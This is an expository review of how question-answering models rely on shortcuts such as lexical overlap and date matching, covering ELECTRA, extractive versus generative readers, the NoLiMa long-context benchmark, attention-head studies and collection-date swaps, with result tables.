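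One passage says that General Motors' large cars reflected the oil crisis by 1977, that almost all large American cars had shrunk by 1979, and that Chrysler stopped making its large luxury sedans in 1981. The passage answers the question of by which year the cars had shrunk (1979), but not the question of what vehicle category Chrysler changed to in 1977, even though it contains both "Chrysler" and "1977".

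The main test used ELECTRA, a model with BERT's architecture that was pretrained to detect replaced words. ELECTRA only had to predict whether each question had an answer.

| Model | Passes | Answerable | Unanswerable | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-base | 1 | 90.8 | 53.7 | 83.5 |
| ELECTRA-base | 6 | 90.5 | 54.6 | 83.5 |
| ELECTRA-large | 1 | 89.5 | 71.4 | 90.3 |
| ELECTRA-large | 6 | 91.1 | 72.3 | 91.0 |

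The larger model halved the gap between the two kinds of question, while five more passes through the data changed almost nothing. This gives little support to the paper's claim that longer training helps, although ELECTRA-large did have a wider gap halfway through its first pass.

The gap may not come entirely from overlap, because a model that predicts "answerable" too often would also have one, whatever words the question shares with the passage. ELECTRA-large also scored seven points higher on ordinary SQuAD 2.0 questions, so some of its gain on ALSQA could reflect better reading comprehension in general.

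### Marking an answer and writing one

BERT can only choose a start and an end in the passage. A generative reader writes its answer one token at a time, and each token can come from its whole vocabulary. The probability of an answer with tokens a_1 to a_K, given question q and passage c, is

p(a | q, c) = Π_t p(a_t | a_1 … a_(t−1), q, c)

A model that generates its answer can reword it, combine two facts, or write that the passage doesn't contain the answer. It can also write a date that appears nowhere in the text, which BERT can't do.

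The training loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, so a model that has learned to answer "when" questions by copying the only date in the passage gets a low loss whether it marks the date or writes it.

*Choose Your QA Model Wisely* (Luo, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) compared extractive and generative readers built on the same pretrained models, T5 and BART. Both models have an encoder that reads the text and a decoder that normally writes the output. The extractive readers used both parts to score the start and end positions of the answer. The researchers trained the readers on six datasets, separately or together, and also tested them on six others. The table gives average F1.

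| Model | Training | Datasets used in training | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, marking | Separate | 79.1 | 60.0 |
| T5, writing | Separate | 81.0 | 61.8 |
| BART, marking | Separate | 77.3 | 59.3 |
| BART, writing | Separate | 70.2 | 53.5 |
| T5, marking | Together | 79.9 | 62.6 |
| T5, writing | Together | 81.2 | 63.7 |
| BART, marking | Together | 77.6 | 62.7 |
| BART, writing | Together | 78.6 | 60.5 |

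Generating answers worked better than marking them in the passage for T5, but usually worse for BART. Across all the models they tried, Luo and colleagues found that marking answers worked better on short passages and unfamiliar datasets, while generating them worked better on long passages. T5 was an exception to the finding about unfamiliar datasets.

None of these scores separates questions that a shortcut can answer from the rest, so they don't show which kind of reader relies less on shortcuts.

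### Questions that share no words with the evidence

Large language models also generate their answers, and they can process whole books. NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether they can find information in long text without lexical overlap. A sentence is hidden in a long stretch of book text, and the model must answer a question that shares no keywords with that sentence.

In an example from *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026), the hidden sentence is "Then Stuart mentioned that he has been vegan for years," and the question is which character can't eat brandade. To answer, a model has to know that brandade contains fish and that vegans don't eat fish. An easier version of the question asks about fish-based meals and takes one inference instead of two.

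Early-2025 models did well on short texts but badly on long ones. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 81.2% of the questions correctly with 250 tokens of text and 32.7% with 32,000. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason before answering, fell from 94.7% to 45.6%.

One remedy was to label parts of the text by the kind of information they contain and define the labels in the prompt. With labels based on the benchmark's keywords, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 52.4% at 32,000 tokens. Because the labels appear in both the prompt and the text, part of the gain may come from restoring a literal match.

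Banerjee and colleagues adapted NoLiMa in October 2026 and tested newer models on up to a million characters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for one-inference questions before the slash and for two-inference questions after it.

| Model | 10,000 characters | 100,000 | 500,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 94 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 88 | 88 / 75 |
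| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 / 69 | 100 / 81 | 100 / 69 | 100 / 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 / 100 | 100 / 56 | 88 / 38 | 100 / 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 / 88 | 100 / 81 | 75 / 38 | too long |

GPT-5 got nearly everything right, so the lack of shared words is still an obstacle for some models but not all. But each score is based on only 16 cases, so a single case changes it by 6.25 points. The questions also came from just two of NoLiMa's groups of hidden sentences, one about vegans and one about lactose intolerance, which makes the scores hard to compare with the earlier ones for Claude. The comparison does not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

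Asking for the line numbers of the evidence sometimes changed the answers. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 69% to 100% on the harder questions at 500,000 characters, but lowered GPT-4o's score from 88% to 62%.

### Failures caused by length alone

A low score on a long NoLiMa text doesn't by itself show that the lack of word overlap caused the failure. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put all the information needed for a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end, and irrelevant text in between. In a separate test, they asked the models to repeat the information and the question word for word.

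With about 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could do this for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on the problems was still 24.2% lower than with short inputs. Accuracy also fell when the filler was only blank space, and even when the researchers blocked all attention to it.

The effect varied widely among the closed models tested. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost one point on the multiple-choice problems and Claude 3.5 lost 68. These models are now old, and newer ones may differ.

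To isolate the effect of overlap, researchers would need to keep the length the same and change only the wording. Banerjee and colleagues come close with a second test, in which the question does share words with the evidence. The models have to name the smart wearable launched by a company based in Mumbai, and the product and the city appear in two separate sentences. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 98% or above at every length, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 93% or above up to 700,000 characters.

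Length alone therefore can't easily explain why Sonnet 4.5 fell to 38% on the harder NoLiMa questions at 500,000 characters. The lack of lexical overlap could explain the drop, but so could the extra knowledge those questions need. The surrounding text also differed between the tests, since the second used lists of unrelated facts that were easy to rule out.

Qwen3-4B, a smaller open model, shows a similar contrast. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports its scores on NoLiMa and on QA-1, a question-answering task not designed to remove words shared by the question and the text. As the input grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 75.4% on QA-1 and from 30.6% to 4.0% on NoLiMa.

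### Attention heads that carry the answer

Experiments on the internal workings of language models give some idea of how they get an answer from the text. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* studies Vicuna, Phi-3 and Llama-3-8B. The researchers wrote 1,000 contexts that contradict what the models already know, for example by putting the Space Needle in New York. A model that answers "New York" when asked where the Space Needle is must have used the context.

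They then ran the model on a version with a different subject and answer, such as Big Sur and California. They copied the output of one component from this run into the original run and kept the other components at their original values. The score of a component is

score = 1 − p(original answer after the swap)

Replacing about ten attention heads together gave an average score above 0.95, meaning the models gave the original answer an average probability below 0.05. When the models answered from memory instead, reaching a similar score took more than 30 heads, and few of the important heads were the same in both cases.

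One head in each model attended strongly to the answer in the context, often even when the model ignored the context and answered from memory. The researchers used this head to identify the likely source of an answer, and adding that information to the prompt improved accuracy by up to 9%.

The swap shows that the answer depends on these heads, but not that these heads alone could produce it. The swap also changed the subject and the answer together, so a head could have selected "New York" because it is a place, because it is near "Space Needle", or because earlier layers had already encoded the question's meaning.

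A head that looks at the right words may also contribute nothing to the answer. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, therefore measured what heads add to the output. Suppose the text connects a character called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, and the model has to answer "Yuki". The contribution of a head from the token at position j is

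contribution = α_j × u · (W v_j)

where α_j is the head's attention to that token, W v_j is the vector it produces from it, and u is the output layer's vector for the answer. In their illustration, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention of 0.30 but contributes almost nothing to "Yuki". Another gives it only 0.08 and contributes 1.3.

Gema and colleagues scored each attention head by its total contribution from the hidden sentence minus its typical contribution from an equally long piece of the remaining text. They then disabled the highest-scoring heads by replacing the vectors that control their attention with average ones.

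Disabling 50 attention heads in Qwen3-8B lowered its ROUGE-L score, which measures how closely an answer matches the reference, from 0.401 to zero on NoLiMa texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Disabling 50 heads chosen by an older method, which selects heads that copy the words they attend to, lowered it to 0.292. The model could still do simple arithmetic and recall facts from pretraining.

The method chooses heads that push toward the answer and then removes them, which could make the test circular. To check this, the researchers disabled heads that also contributed strongly to the answer but mainly from the rest of the text, and scores hardly changed. In Gemma-3-27B, however, a version of the method based on attention alone, rather than output, found heads whose removal did more damage.

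These results suggest that models use particular heads to retrieve an answer by meaning, but don't show how the model identifies the Eiffel Tower as relevant. The results also provide little evidence about type matching, because no experiment compared a text with one candidate to a text with several.

### Dates that redirect an answer

*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tests how dates attached to a text affect the answer. Models receive two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with the date of its last edit and the date someone collected it. The collection date gives no information about when the facts changed. One question is which team the hockey player Jordan Harris played for on July 16, 2025.

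| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Columbus Blue Jackets | Boston Bruins |
| Last edit | August 30, 2024 | July 8, 2025 |
| Collection date | July 17, 2025 | July 16, 2025 |
| Collection date after the swap | July 16, 2025 | July 17, 2025 |

The correct answer is still the Boston Bruins when the collection dates are swapped. But across 595 pages, the swap lowered exact match by 38 to 51 points in five open-weight models, which mostly switched to the older answer. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. On a smaller set of 128 pages, the loss was still 38 to 51 points when the models were told not to choose by collection date.

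This resembles the overlap shortcut, because the date in the question matches a date beside the wrong text. The match doesn't have to be literal, since the loss was still 32 to 53 points when the question spelled out the month and the collection dates used only numbers. Type matching can't explain the result, because both versions name a team.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were much less sensitive. On the 128 pages, the swap lowered their scores by 0.4 to 2.3 points, too little to establish a real effect. On invented records, both scored 100% when set to reason at length. With less reasoning, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14 points, but nearly all of its responses still contained the correct answer, often with extra text that exact-match scoring doesn't allow.

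Reasoning may explain part of the difference. Letting Qwen3.5-35B reason first reduced its loss from 30 points to 11. But Nemotron-3-Nano lost 52 points even with reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between the models.

### When the text does not contain the answer

None of these studies tests a large language model on a passage whose only date doesn't answer a "when" question. BERT's mistakes on such passages don't show how current models would behave, because those models differ from BERT in training, size and how they produce answers, and they can be instructed to decline.

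The nearest evidence is from Banerjee and colleagues, who asked models about one research paper placed among ten others and told them to say so if the text didn't contain the answer. Another model graded the responses from 0 to 1. On 12 questions that the paper didn't answer, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.08, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.50, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.58. Three open-weight models averaged 0.50 to 0.53 on a larger set of 50.

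The figures for GPT-5 should be treated with caution. It began a third of its responses to the 12 questions with "Unanswerable", which is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.08. The grades also don't show whether a wrong answer came from a fitting phrase in one of the other ten papers, which would be the error most similar to picking the only date in a passage.
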